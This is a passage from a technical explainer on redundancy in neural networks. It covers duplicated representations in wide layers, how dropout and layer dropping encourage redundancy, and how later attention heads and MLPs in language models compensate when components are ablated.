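σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, averaging four copies reduces the error to 0.625 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505, but adding more copies can never bring it below 0.5. With ρ = 1, the copies are exact duplicates with identical errors, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error at all.

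### Clones in wide layers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found evidence that some image classifiers contain copies with independent noise. They kept a random group of neurons in a network's last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured the error without retraining. Unlike the probe test, this measures how well the network's own output weights work with only part of the layer.

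Above a critical size, a random group of neurons made about as many errors on new images as a complete network whose last layer had the same number of neurons. It also classified almost all the training images correctly. The critical size was about 50 neurons for telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, 100 for CIFAR10 and 200 for CIFAR100. The full layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 neurons, so each had room for at least five such groups. Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones because each carries the same information as the full layer, although the neurons within a clone can differ from one another.

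To check that the clones differed only by noise, Doimo and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicted the activity of every neuron in the layer from the neurons in one group. For groups above the critical size, the formula explained nearly all of the variation, and the small errors that remained were almost uncorrelated between neurons. If the group had missed some feature of the images, many neurons would have shared the resulting error.

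The networks' errors on new images also fell roughly as averaging would predict. As a layer got wider, the network's error approached that of a large ensemble of networks. The remaining gap shrank in proportion to 1/√W, where W is the width, so quadrupling the width halved the gap. The standard deviation of an average of independent errors shrinks at the same rate. This is weaker evidence than the near-zero correlations, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, and Doimo and colleagues note that earlier work found a gap proportional to 1/W in networks trained without weight decay.

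They found clones only under certain conditions:

- The network has to be wide enough, and not only in its last layer. Widening the last layer of an otherwise narrow network didn't help.
- Training has to include weight decay. Without it, the errors in a wide network trained on CIFAR10 stayed correlated.
- Training has to continue until the network classifies every training image correctly. In one network this happened at around the 160th pass through the data, and the clones took about 20 more passes to reach the same point, while accuracy on new images improved slightly.

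ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet did not meet the last condition. A network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the usual number, still got about 8% of its training images wrong. It had no clones, and a random half of the layer's neurons was not enough to reconstruct the rest.

This need not contradict the finding that a fifth of ResNet50's neurons is nearly enough for CIFAR10, because the two tests measure different things. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier and accepted a small loss of accuracy. Doimo and colleagues tested whether part of the layer could replace the whole layer. A subset of neurons can hold most of the information needed to tell cats from trucks but still lack details that the full layer uses to separate 1,000 categories.

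### What extra width is used for

Doimo and colleagues suggest that a network uses extra neurons to represent new features until it reaches a critical width, and to copy existing features after that. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) examined a wider range of image classifiers, from a quarter of the standard width to four times it, and counted two kinds of unit, prunable and redundant. To count prunable units, they deleted units at random and recorded how many they could remove before more than 20% of the network's answers changed. They called a unit redundant if its activity was approximately a weighted sum of the activities of others in its layer. This definition covers more than copies, since a unit that outputs the sum of two others also counts as redundant.

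When Casper and colleagues doubled a network's width, the number of prunable units, the number of redundant units, or both usually more than doubled. The number of other units also rose, but more slowly, so not all of the added units were spare.

They also constructed networks with prunable units but no redundant ones, and vice versa. A unit that does something unique is prunable if later layers give it zero weight. Two identical units can feed the same output with weights of, say, 51 and −49. When both units output 1, they contribute a total of 2, but deleting the first changes that to −49, so it isn't prunable.

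A trained network's starting weights partly determined which kinds of unit it contained. In one family of networks, small random starting values produced more prunable units, and larger values produced more redundant units. Both kinds also appeared in networks that had memorized random labels, so their presence doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful about the images.

Casper and colleagues found that weight decay had only a modest effect, while Doimo and colleagues found no clones without it. The results may differ partly because Casper and colleagues ignored the last 5% of the variation when counting redundant units, whereas the clone test depends on whether the small leftover errors are independent.

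*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) measured how many directions the activations in MLP layers use as the layers get wider. A count that includes weak directions rose steadily with width in the LLaMA, GPT-2 and nGPT families, while a count dominated by the strongest directions rose more slowly and less regularly. Much of the extra width therefore goes to directions in which activity varies only slightly. This variation could be noise or information that matters for rare inputs, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

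### Spread-out information in language models

For language models, the closest equivalent of the random-subset test uses text encoders, which turn texts into vectors. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tested six encoders on 14 retrieval tasks and 12 classification tasks. Removing a random half of each vector's entries lowered performance by less than 10%, and the choice of half made little difference.

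They doubt that duplication explains this. As they trained one encoder, the correlations between entries fell, but half-length vectors kept the same share of full performance. They also tested removing one entry at a time. In an encoder called E5-large, removing any one of 430 entries out of 1,024 slightly raised average classification performance. A random half of the entries would therefore include both helpful and harmful ones, whose effects partly cancel. Each removal changed the score by only a few ten-thousandths, so some of the 430 may have looked harmful by chance, though many were harmful on several tasks.

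Neurons can be redundant as a group even when pairs of them are only weakly correlated on average. Suppose 1,000 neurons each respond to a random direction in the same 100-dimensional space. The average absolute correlation between two of them would be about 0.08, but almost any 100 of the neurons would be enough to reconstruct the other 900.

The share of a vector that can be removed varies widely. In *To MRL or not to MRL* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues compared ordinary encoders with encoders trained to work with shortened vectors. The ordinary ones did as well or better until about 80% of the vector was gone, although the researchers cut entries from the end, not at random. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two encoders lost little classification performance with only eight entries left, while E5-large lost about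 13 points with 128 left. Retrieval was more sensitive than classification. When Takeshita and colleagues, in their 2025 study, shortened the vectors that language models use to choose each next word, performance on some text-generation tasks fell sharply.

Information can also be spread over several directions within a layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that deleting the one direction a trained probe reads doesn't remove the information. A small drop in performance after that deletion therefore doesn't show that the model's performance didn't depend on the information, though researchers sometimes conclude this. When the paper's researchers erased the whole set of directions that carried the information, no linear probe could recover it, and the models performed worse.

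Probes can also make information look more duplicated than it is. *Output Dilution* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model encodes moral features of text equally strongly in all 64 of its experts, and argues that this happens because training spreads useful features over all available capacity. But the experts in a layer all read from the same residual stream, so a probe might find a feature in every expert because it was present in their input, even if only a few experts use it.

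Deletion experiments give more direct evidence about what the neurons do. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, then tried every combination of the six. They measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when they don't change.

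With all six neurons present, the divergence was 0.06, and removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. The neuron in layer 14 could perform most of the group's function alone, but two of the others could perform it better without that neuron. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

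Other groups of neurons in the same model don't have this protection. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Even for the "an" neurons, the experiment doesn't show that all six were doing the same job at once. They are in different layers, so removing an early one could also have changed how strongly the later ones responded.

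## What dropout does to redundancy

Averaging several noisy copies of a feature can lower error even in an undamaged network. Copies are more useful under dropout, which removes a random selection of neurons at every training step, so we might expect dropout to make networks more redundant. Experiments on small networks mostly support this, but one on a full-sized image classifier found almost no effect.

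### How dropout works

To use dropout on a layer, an engineer chooses a keep probability q. Papers usually quote the dropout rate, which is 1 − q. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. For every neuron in the layer and every training example, the program draws a random number b, which is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.
2. It multiplies the neuron's activation by b/q. A dropped neuron outputs 0, and a surviving neuron outputs more than usual (twice as much if q is 0.5).
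3. It finishes the forward pass, computes the loss and updates the weights by gradient descent.
4. It makes fresh draws for the next step, so a different set of neurons drops out.

Dividing by q keeps each neuron's average output the same, since the factor b/q averages 1. After training, the engineer turns dropout off, and every neuron passes on its output unscaled.

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to prevent co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only in combination with particular other neurons. Srivastava and colleagues (2014) compared dropout with sexual reproduction, which mixes genes so that each gene has to work with a changing set of other genes.

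### Why copies lower the expected error

The effect is easy to calculate for a single linear unit, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs xᵢ and tries to match a target y. With dropout on the inputs, its output is

w₁x₁·b₁/q + w₂x₂·b₂/q + … + wₙxₙ·bₙ/q

Each factor bᵢ/q has an average of 1 and a variance of (1 − q)/q. The i-th term therefore has an average of wᵢxᵢ and a variance of ((1 − q)/q)·wᵢ²xᵢ². The draws are independent, so the variances add. The expected squared error of a random output is the squared error of its average plus its variance, which gives

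expected error = (y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + ((1 − q)/q) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The first term is the error without dropout. The second is a penalty that dropout adds, although nobody wrote it into the loss.

Suppose that q is 0.5, every input is 1 and the target is 1. A unit that puts a weight of 1 on a single input has no error without dropout, but its penalty is 1 × 1² = 1. With dropout, the input drops out half the time, giving an output of 0, and survives at double strength the other half, giving an output of 2, so the squared error is 1 in both cases.

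Suppose four identical inputs each have a weight of ¼. The penalty is 4 × (¼)² = 0.25. This is lower than with a single input because dropout usually removes only some of the four, so the output stays closer to 1. With n identical inputs, each with a weight of 1/n, the penalty is 1/n.

Unlike ordinary noise, dropout hits exact duplicates independently, so even an exact copy reduces the expected error.

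The penalty resembles weight decay, which also prefers several small weights to one large one, but it depends on wᵢxᵢ and not on the weight alone. If we double an input and halve its weight, the dropout penalty stays the same, while the weight decay penalty on wᵢ² falls to a quarter. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that the dropout penalty is also unaffected by the scale of the inputs in networks with many layers. In a deep network, however, the penalty can be negative and can depend on the correct answers, which never happens in a single layer of this general type.

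### When the copies have to come from somewhere

The example started with four identical inputs, but in a hidden layer, training has to create the copies. Each copy uses a neuron that could have represented something else.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out the result for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step. If vᵢ is the list of weights coming into hidden unit i and uᵢ the list of weights going out, dropout on the hidden layer adds the penalty

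((1 − q)/q) · Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. They proved that in the best possible network the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ is the same for every hidden unit, so no unit has more influence than another. In their experiments, with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, training evened out these products quickly, and higher dropout rates did so faster.

Units can have equal influence without duplicating each other. Suppose a network with two hidden units has to reproduce two unrelated numbers of equal size. One unit can carry the first number and the other the second. The two units then have equal influence, but removing either one loses the number it carries.

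Mianjy and colleagues also proved that dropout favours networks that carry fewer distinct signals. It weakens every signal and removes the weakest ones altogether. To see how this leads to copies, take a network with two unrelated inputs of equal variance. Its first output should be 2 times the first input, and its second output should be 0.5 times the second input. With q at 0.5, their formula gives these multipliers for the best network:

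| Hidden units | First multiplier (target 2) | Second multiplier (target 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 1.93 | 0.43 |

Two hidden units are enough to get both outputs exactly right without dropout, but with dropout, the best two-unit network uses both units to carry the stronger signal and omits the weaker one. A wider network can keep both signals because the penalty from dropout is spread over more units.

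*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in terms of information. If a layer has information capacity C and dropout erases a fraction D of its neurons, the layer can reliably pass on only about C(1 − D). Even that requires some form of error correction, in which the surviving neurons make up for the erased ones. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a layer that was using its full capacity would have to lose half its information.

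### Small networks trained with and without dropout

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured redundancy directly in networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. Some networks learned to copy the first of two input bits and ignore the second. Others learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.

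Researchers measured how much information each pair of neurons in a layer gave about the state of the next layer. They counted information as redundant if either neuron alone gave it, and as synergistic if it required both. On both tasks, redundancy in the hidden layers rose with the dropout rate, which was set to 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. In the copying networks, dropout also reduced the information from the irrelevant second bit.

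Proca and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks one at a time, without retraining. Copying networks trained with dropout kept their performance until more than half of their neurons were gone, even when the most synergistic ones were removed first. These networks could therefore use the redundant information with their existing weights. With dropout, XOR networks tolerated losing more of their least synergistic neurons, but their performance still fell quickly when the most synergistic ones were removed.

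Unsurprisingly, ten neurons had room for several copies of one bit. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, found duplication in much wider layers. They derived the same kind of penalty as in the linear unit for dropout on the last hidden layer of a nonlinear network, and tested whether it explains dropout's effects. Trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons reached 79% accuracy on new images without dropout. Accuracy exceeded 88% with dropout, and also with the penalty added to the loss instead of dropout.

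The penalty also makes neurons more alike. Suppose that two neurons must together output 1 on each of two training examples. If each neuron contributes 1 on a different example and 0 on the other, the squared contributions sum to 2. If each contributes ½ on both examples, they sum to 1. In this example, dropout thus penalizes specialization twice as much as duplication, although both give the correct outputs.

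Zhang and Xu saw this happen in training and call it condensation, which means that the incoming weights of many neurons line up along a few directions. When a network learned a function that a single neuron could compute, its neurons' incoming weights ended up pointing in only two directions with dropout, but didn't line up without it. If two neurons of the common ReLU type have incoming weights (including the constant term) that point the same way, their outputs are the same up to a scaling factor, so an engineer could merge these duplicates.

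In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, dropout also reduced the number of distinct directions in the layers that Zhang and Xu examined. They tested another kind of random noise by training a network on two examples at a time, which makes each gradient step very noisy, and found no significant condensation. In several of these experiments, though, they deliberately chose starting weights from which condensation doesn't normally happen. Other starting weights can produce it without dropout, so dropout isn't the only cause of aligned neurons.

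Copies of some features should leave less room for others, and Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found fewer features under dropout. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, their count of effective features is

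F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with between 16 and 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks of four bits each. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the count fell steadily, by up to half, with the largest drops in narrow networks. The linear example showed the same pattern, where a network with two hidden units lost its weaker signal and a network with eight kept it.

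Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, leaving room for fewer features. They call the finding preliminary, and they didn't count the copies of each feature. Accuracy also fell as the dropout rate rose, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less of the task.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that dropout made small image classifiers easier to divide into separate groups of neurons. One might expect the opposite, because dropout could make each neuron draw on many neurons in the layer before, since any of them might disappear. The classifiers had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers divided each pruned network into four groups and scored how much of the connection weight ran between groups, so a lower score means more separate groups. Dropout lowered the average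 score from 2.00 to 1.84 on handwritten digits, from 1.88 to 1.73 on pictures of clothing, and from 2.06 to 1.84 on CIFAR-10.

The score doesn't show whether the groups contain copies of the same information or quite different information. Proca and colleagues cite work by Lange and colleagues (2022) that links greater clustering under dropout to neurons becoming more similar, which would fit with duplication. Two later papers by the same researchers have since replaced the 2020 paper, so its figures are best treated as provisional.

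### Why ResNet50 hardly changed

Nanda and colleagues expected dropout to increase diffused redundancy, their measure of how many neurons a new linear classifier can do without. They trained versions of ResNet50 on ImageNet with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in the last layer before the output. The rate made almost no difference on any of their tests. Training a version with DeCov, a penalty on correlations between neurons, made almost no difference either. They conclude that diffused redundancy may be inevitable in any layer that is wide enough.

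This doesn't directly contradict the experiments on small networks, because the measurements are so different. Dropout may have had little effect on CIFAR-10 because redundancy already seemed to be near its maximum there. But it also had little effect on Flowers, where a standard ResNet50 could do without only 20% of this layer's neurons, which left plenty of room for redundancy to increase.

A better explanation may be that dropout changed how the network used the layer rather than what information it held. Suppose that 50 neurons already carry a feature, but the output weights rely mainly on five of them. Dropout penalizes this, and gradient descent can reduce the penalty by spreading the output weights over all 50. The network would then tolerate losing neurons better, but Nanda and colleagues would see no change because their probes don't use the network's own output weights.

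In contrast, Proca and colleagues removed neurons and kept the network's own weights. Doing the same to the dropout-trained versions of ResNet50 would test the explanation that dropout changed only the output weights. If it did, these networks should keep more of their accuracy than ordinary ones after random deletions, even though new classifiers do equally well on both.

The position and width of the layer probably matter too. Nanda and colleagues applied dropout to a single layer of 2,048 neurons, after the network had extracted its features from the image, so the penalty affected earlier layers only through that one. The penalty for a feature shared evenly among n neurons is proportional to 1/n. At a dropout rate of 0.5, it would be 0.1 in a layer of ten neurons but only about 0.0005 in a layer of 2,048. Once a feature is spread over a few hundred neurons, spreading it further reduces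 the penalty very little.

Width alone can't explain the difference, since Zhang and Xu found strong condensation in layers of 1,000 neurons, though on much simpler tasks. A network that imitates one neuron loses nothing when its other 999 become duplicates. But if the task is to separate 1,000 kinds of object, the network would make many more mistakes if its neurons lined up along a few directions. Dropout can turn neurons into copies only when the benefit of duplication outweighs the value of what those neurons would otherwise do.

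### Dropping whole layers

Engineers can apply the same idea to layers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, trained image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total, much as in a transformer. At each training step they skipped a random selection of blocks and passed the total on unchanged. The chance of keeping a block fell gradually from nearly 1 at the start of the network to 0.5 at the end. After training they used every block and multiplied its output by its chance of having been kept.

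On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error of a 110-layer network from about 6.4% to 5.2%, and a 1,202-layer network reached 4.91%. Huang and colleagues wanted to make very deep networks faster and easier to train, not to make them survive the loss of layers.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from trained networks and measured the damage. Stochastic depth made the networks only slightly more resilient because, as with ResNet50 and dropout, ordinary networks of this type already had most of the robustness that the training method encourages.

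LayerDrop, by contrast, is meant to make layers removable. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) introduced it for transformers in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*. They skipped random layers during training so that an engineer could later delete layers and use the smaller model without retraining it. If a transformer has N layers and the engineer plans to keep r of them, the average number of layers in use during training matches the plan when

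drop rate = 1 − r/N

For example, the formula gives a drop rate of 0.5 for a model meant to keep 8 of its 16 layers. Fan and colleagues mostly used 0.2, because their models tolerated more deletion than the formula implies, and recommended 0.5 only for very small final models. Simply deleting layers at regular intervals, such as every other layer, worked well. The shortened models performed much better than a transformer trained without LayerDrop and cut by the same number of layers.

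Training can make layers removable when it exposes the network to the same damage it will have later. But the accuracy of a shortened model doesn't show whether the remaining layers duplicated the deleted ones, compensated for them, or worked without them.

### Language models without dropout

Dropout was once standard in language models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which date from 2018 to 2020, all used a rate of 0.1. Most large language models now don't use it in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Meta's report on LLaMA, for instance, doesn't mention dropout.

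Dropout is usually used to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Overfitting is a serious risk when data are scarce. Zhang and Xu trained a small transformer on 2,048 examples from a translation dataset, and its accuracy on new examples was 49.3% with dropout and 34.7% without. But large language models usually see most of their text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorize it, and dropout takes up capacity for little benefit.

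Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) measured how much dropout harms performance in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT on a 10-billion-token sample of web text, with a dropout rate of 0 or 0.1. They also trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights on a large mixed collection of text, with a rate of 0 or 0.3, and tested the larger model at 0.15 as well. The models without dropout had lower loss on unseen text. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. BERT without dropout answered more questions correctly after further training, and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

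In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning. Liu and colleagues also tried using dropout for only the first 35% of training, because earlier work had found that this helps some networks fit their data, but the results were worse than with no dropout. Their largest model is small by current standards, and they didn't have the resources to measure how the harm from dropout changes with model size.

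They then looked for signs that dropout affects how a model stores facts. If a fact is stored in several places, changing it should be harder, because an editing method would have to find and alter every copy. They took facts such as who holds a certain position or where a company has its headquarters, swapped the answers around, and tried to edit the BERT models to give the new answers. They used MEND, which trains a helper network to turn an ordinary gradient step into a targeted change to the MLP weights, and ReFT, which leaves the weights alone and adjusts the activations in a few layers.

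With enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the model without dropout. The difference was statistically clear across five runs, although Liu and colleagues call that model only slightly more editable. ReFT worked equally well on both models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store "multiple independent copies of facts". MEND would then miss some copies, while ReFT would be less affected because it changes activations in a separate subspace and depends less on how far apart the stored versions are. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't locate any copies. They avoided the usual methods for finding where a fact is stored because recent studies had cast doubt on them. The model without dropout was also better at predicting text, and a better-trained model might simply give MEND more useful gradients.

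A more direct test would be to train models with and without dropout, disable the neurons that seem to hold a fact, and check whether each model still gives the right answer. If the models trained with dropout did so more often, that would support the idea of extra copies, provided that researchers could rule out self-repair.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, so dropout may have contributed to the backup heads that researchers found in GPT-2 small. But dropout can't be necessary for compensation in general, because the model in the Hydra study was trained without it and still compensated for missing layers.

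## How later layers compensate when a component is removed

Researchers first saw later attention heads take over for removed earlier ones in GPT-2 small, on sentences that followed a narrow pattern. They have since found compensation on ordinary text and in larger models. It usually restores only part of what the missing component contributed, and the amount varies widely from word to word.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

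Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences of the Mary-and-John type. They call the task indirect object identification because the missing name is that of the person who receives the object. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. For each sentence they measured the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A margin of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

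The model has 12 layers of 12 heads. To find the heads that act on the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the logits only along paths that skip all other heads. The margin dropped sharply when they replaced any of the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). It rose when they replaced head 10.7 or 11.10, so these two heads normally lower the score of the right name.

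A name mover head attends from the end of the sentence to an earlier name and copies it to the output. On average, 59% of its attention goes to the right name. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

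The name movers could copy "John" just as well as "Mary", so the choice between them depends on earlier heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this signal to make the name movers attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary".

Wang and colleagues switched heads off by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of sentences. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the signal for a repeated name. They instead used sentences with the same template but three different names, which kept the grammar and removed the signal.

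Wang and colleagues switched off the name mover heads and found that other heads took over the copying. They called these the backup name movers and listed eight, all in the last three layers.

The MLPs showed a similar pattern. Removing any single MLP except the first still let the model perform well, but removing all the later ones together left it unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate whether these MLPs duplicate one another, share the work or compensate for one another.

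### Where the missing contribution comes from

Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and a single template. When they removed the name movers, the small drop in the margin (from 2.57 to 2.29) took the right name from about 13 times as probable as the wrong one to about 10 times. The direct effects of the heads changed far more:

| Heads | Intact model | Without name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
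| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The name movers had contributed 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28, so changes elsewhere offset about 89% of the loss. The eight backup heads account for only about half of that offset. Most of the rest came from the other 133 heads, which together lowered the margin before the removal and raised it slightly afterward.

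Much of this second half probably comes from the two heads that normally lower the right name's score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, removed the same name movers and attributed 39% of the later heads' self-repair to those two, which compensate by a different mechanism from the backups. When the name movers are removed, the backups raise the score for "Mary" and these two heads lower it less.

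Gong and colleagues also compared the drop in the margin from removing heads one at a time with the drop from removing them together:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Drop from joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

While the name movers are in place, removing all the backups lowers the margin by only 0.30. Removing both groups lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the separate drops. For a random set of the same size, the joint drop was about equal to the sum. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the margin remains, and the model still ranks the right name higher in 71% of sentences, compared with 50% by chance. So other parts of the model can also produce the answer, though less reliably.

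The backups respond gradually. As Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then all three name movers, the average size of the backups' outputs rose by 3%, 8% and 15%. The outputs of randomly chosen heads grew by less than 1%. Weakening all three name movers by a quarter at a time produced the same steady rise. A 15% increase in size can't explain why the backups' contribution to the margin tripled, so the content of their outputs must have changed too.

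Head 10.6 is a small example of this compensation. In the intact model, it puts 29% of its attention on the right name but adds only 0.07 to the margin. Removing the name movers raises its contribution to 0.21.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tested another model, Pythia-410M, by removing ten retrieval heads one at a time. These heads find and copy relevant information from earlier in the text. The net response of the backup heads grew gradually as more retrieval heads were removed.

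### Removing whole layers from a larger model

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with seven billion weights, even though it was trained without dropout or random skipping of layers. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might explain the backups in GPT-2 small.

They gave the model 1,209 prompts that each ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they used resample ablation on every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, at the last token position. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked highest.

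In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the attention heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. The other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of each one it lost. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the score of the top prediction, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

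McGrath and colleagues measured compensation across all prompts by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and comparing the total with the ablated layer's direct effect. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where the later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The two quantities were most consistently related at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

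These two percentages measure different things. Suppose that ablating a layer removes 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts, and later layers restore 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1. The share restored is 70%, but the share of variance explained is 100%, because the size of the loss predicts the size of the repair exactly. The 92% therefore means that compensation at layer 23 was predictable. Compensation was still incomplete there, as for every other attention layer after layer 13.

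In the study, compensation was most predictable when layer 23 was ablated. Almost all of it came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less, rather than from other attention heads taking over. Changes in later attention layers contributed much more when the ablated layer was nearer the start of the network.

The method is of little use for studying layers near either end of the model. Early layers have almost no direct effect on the output for later layers to restore, although removing them does a lot of damage because later layers depend on them. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

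Dropout might still affect how much self-repair occurs. Finding out would take a comparison between models trained with and without dropout but otherwise alike.

It is also unclear whether the later layers restore only the missing layer's contribution to the answer or also supply information that it would have passed on to other layers. McGrath and colleagues say that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once.

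### Single heads on ordinary text

Prompts about pairs of names and factual prompts are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families while running them on ordinary text from The Pile, a large mixed collection.

Researchers ablated each attention head in Pythia-1B in turn over a million tokens. For many heads, the correct next token's logit fell on average by less than the head's direct effect. Results were similar in the other models they tested, where many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each contributed most.

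Even some attention heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed self-repair. Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads, and only the final normalization can cause the repair.

Repair was usually partial. Removing a head still caused a small but noticeable drop in the correct token's logit, on average.

Rushing and Nanda found that results from removing single heads were very noisy, though they had expected them to be cleaner than results from removing whole layers, which is a more drastic change. Across 5,000 tokens in Pythia-410M, later components on average compensated for the loss of head 11 in layer 22, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Across the study, compensation on a single token could fall far short of the removed head's direct effect or exceed it.

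Head 14 in layer 20 has a significant direct effect, but the change in the logit after ablating it had no clear relation to that effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may compensate almost completely for some heads like this. Repair varies so much in their data that they rule out a simple rule such as 70% repair, the figure from the Hydra study, for every late head.

Some kinds of head may not be repaired at all. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that previous-token heads and induction heads appear to be exceptions. Previous-token heads copy information from the token just before the current one. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Measurements of direct effects can't settle the question for previous-token heads, because they mostly prepare information for other heads to use.

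Some of Gong and colleagues' results fit this observation. On the names task, removing GPT-2 small's known induction heads lowered the margin by 1.34, and removing the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.31. Each drop is more than four times the drop from removing the name movers, even though the name movers copy the answer to the output. Removing the heads at the end of this process seems to harm the model much less than removing the heads that prepare information for them.

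Rushing and Nanda argue that, because repair is only partial, researchers can still use ablation to find the important parts of a model. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if ablation considerably understates their importance. But the understatement can be large. In the names task, a name mover in GPT-2 small contributes 0.84 to the margin on average, but removing one lowers the margin by only about 0.10.

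### Finding backups by removing other heads first

Gong and colleagues' method for finding backup heads, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of removing a candidate head from the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of primary heads. If the candidate is a backup, removing it should have a larger effect when the primary heads are already gone.

Let z₀ be the logits of the intact model and z_u the logits without head u. Let z_S be the logits without the primary set S, and z_Su the logits without either. The score is

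score(u) = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z₀ − z_u)

where E measures the size of a change in the logits. If the logit of token i changes by vᵢ, and the intact model gives that token probability pᵢ, then

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

Changes to likely tokens count for more. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that all the logits share, since such a shift wouldn't alter the probabilities.

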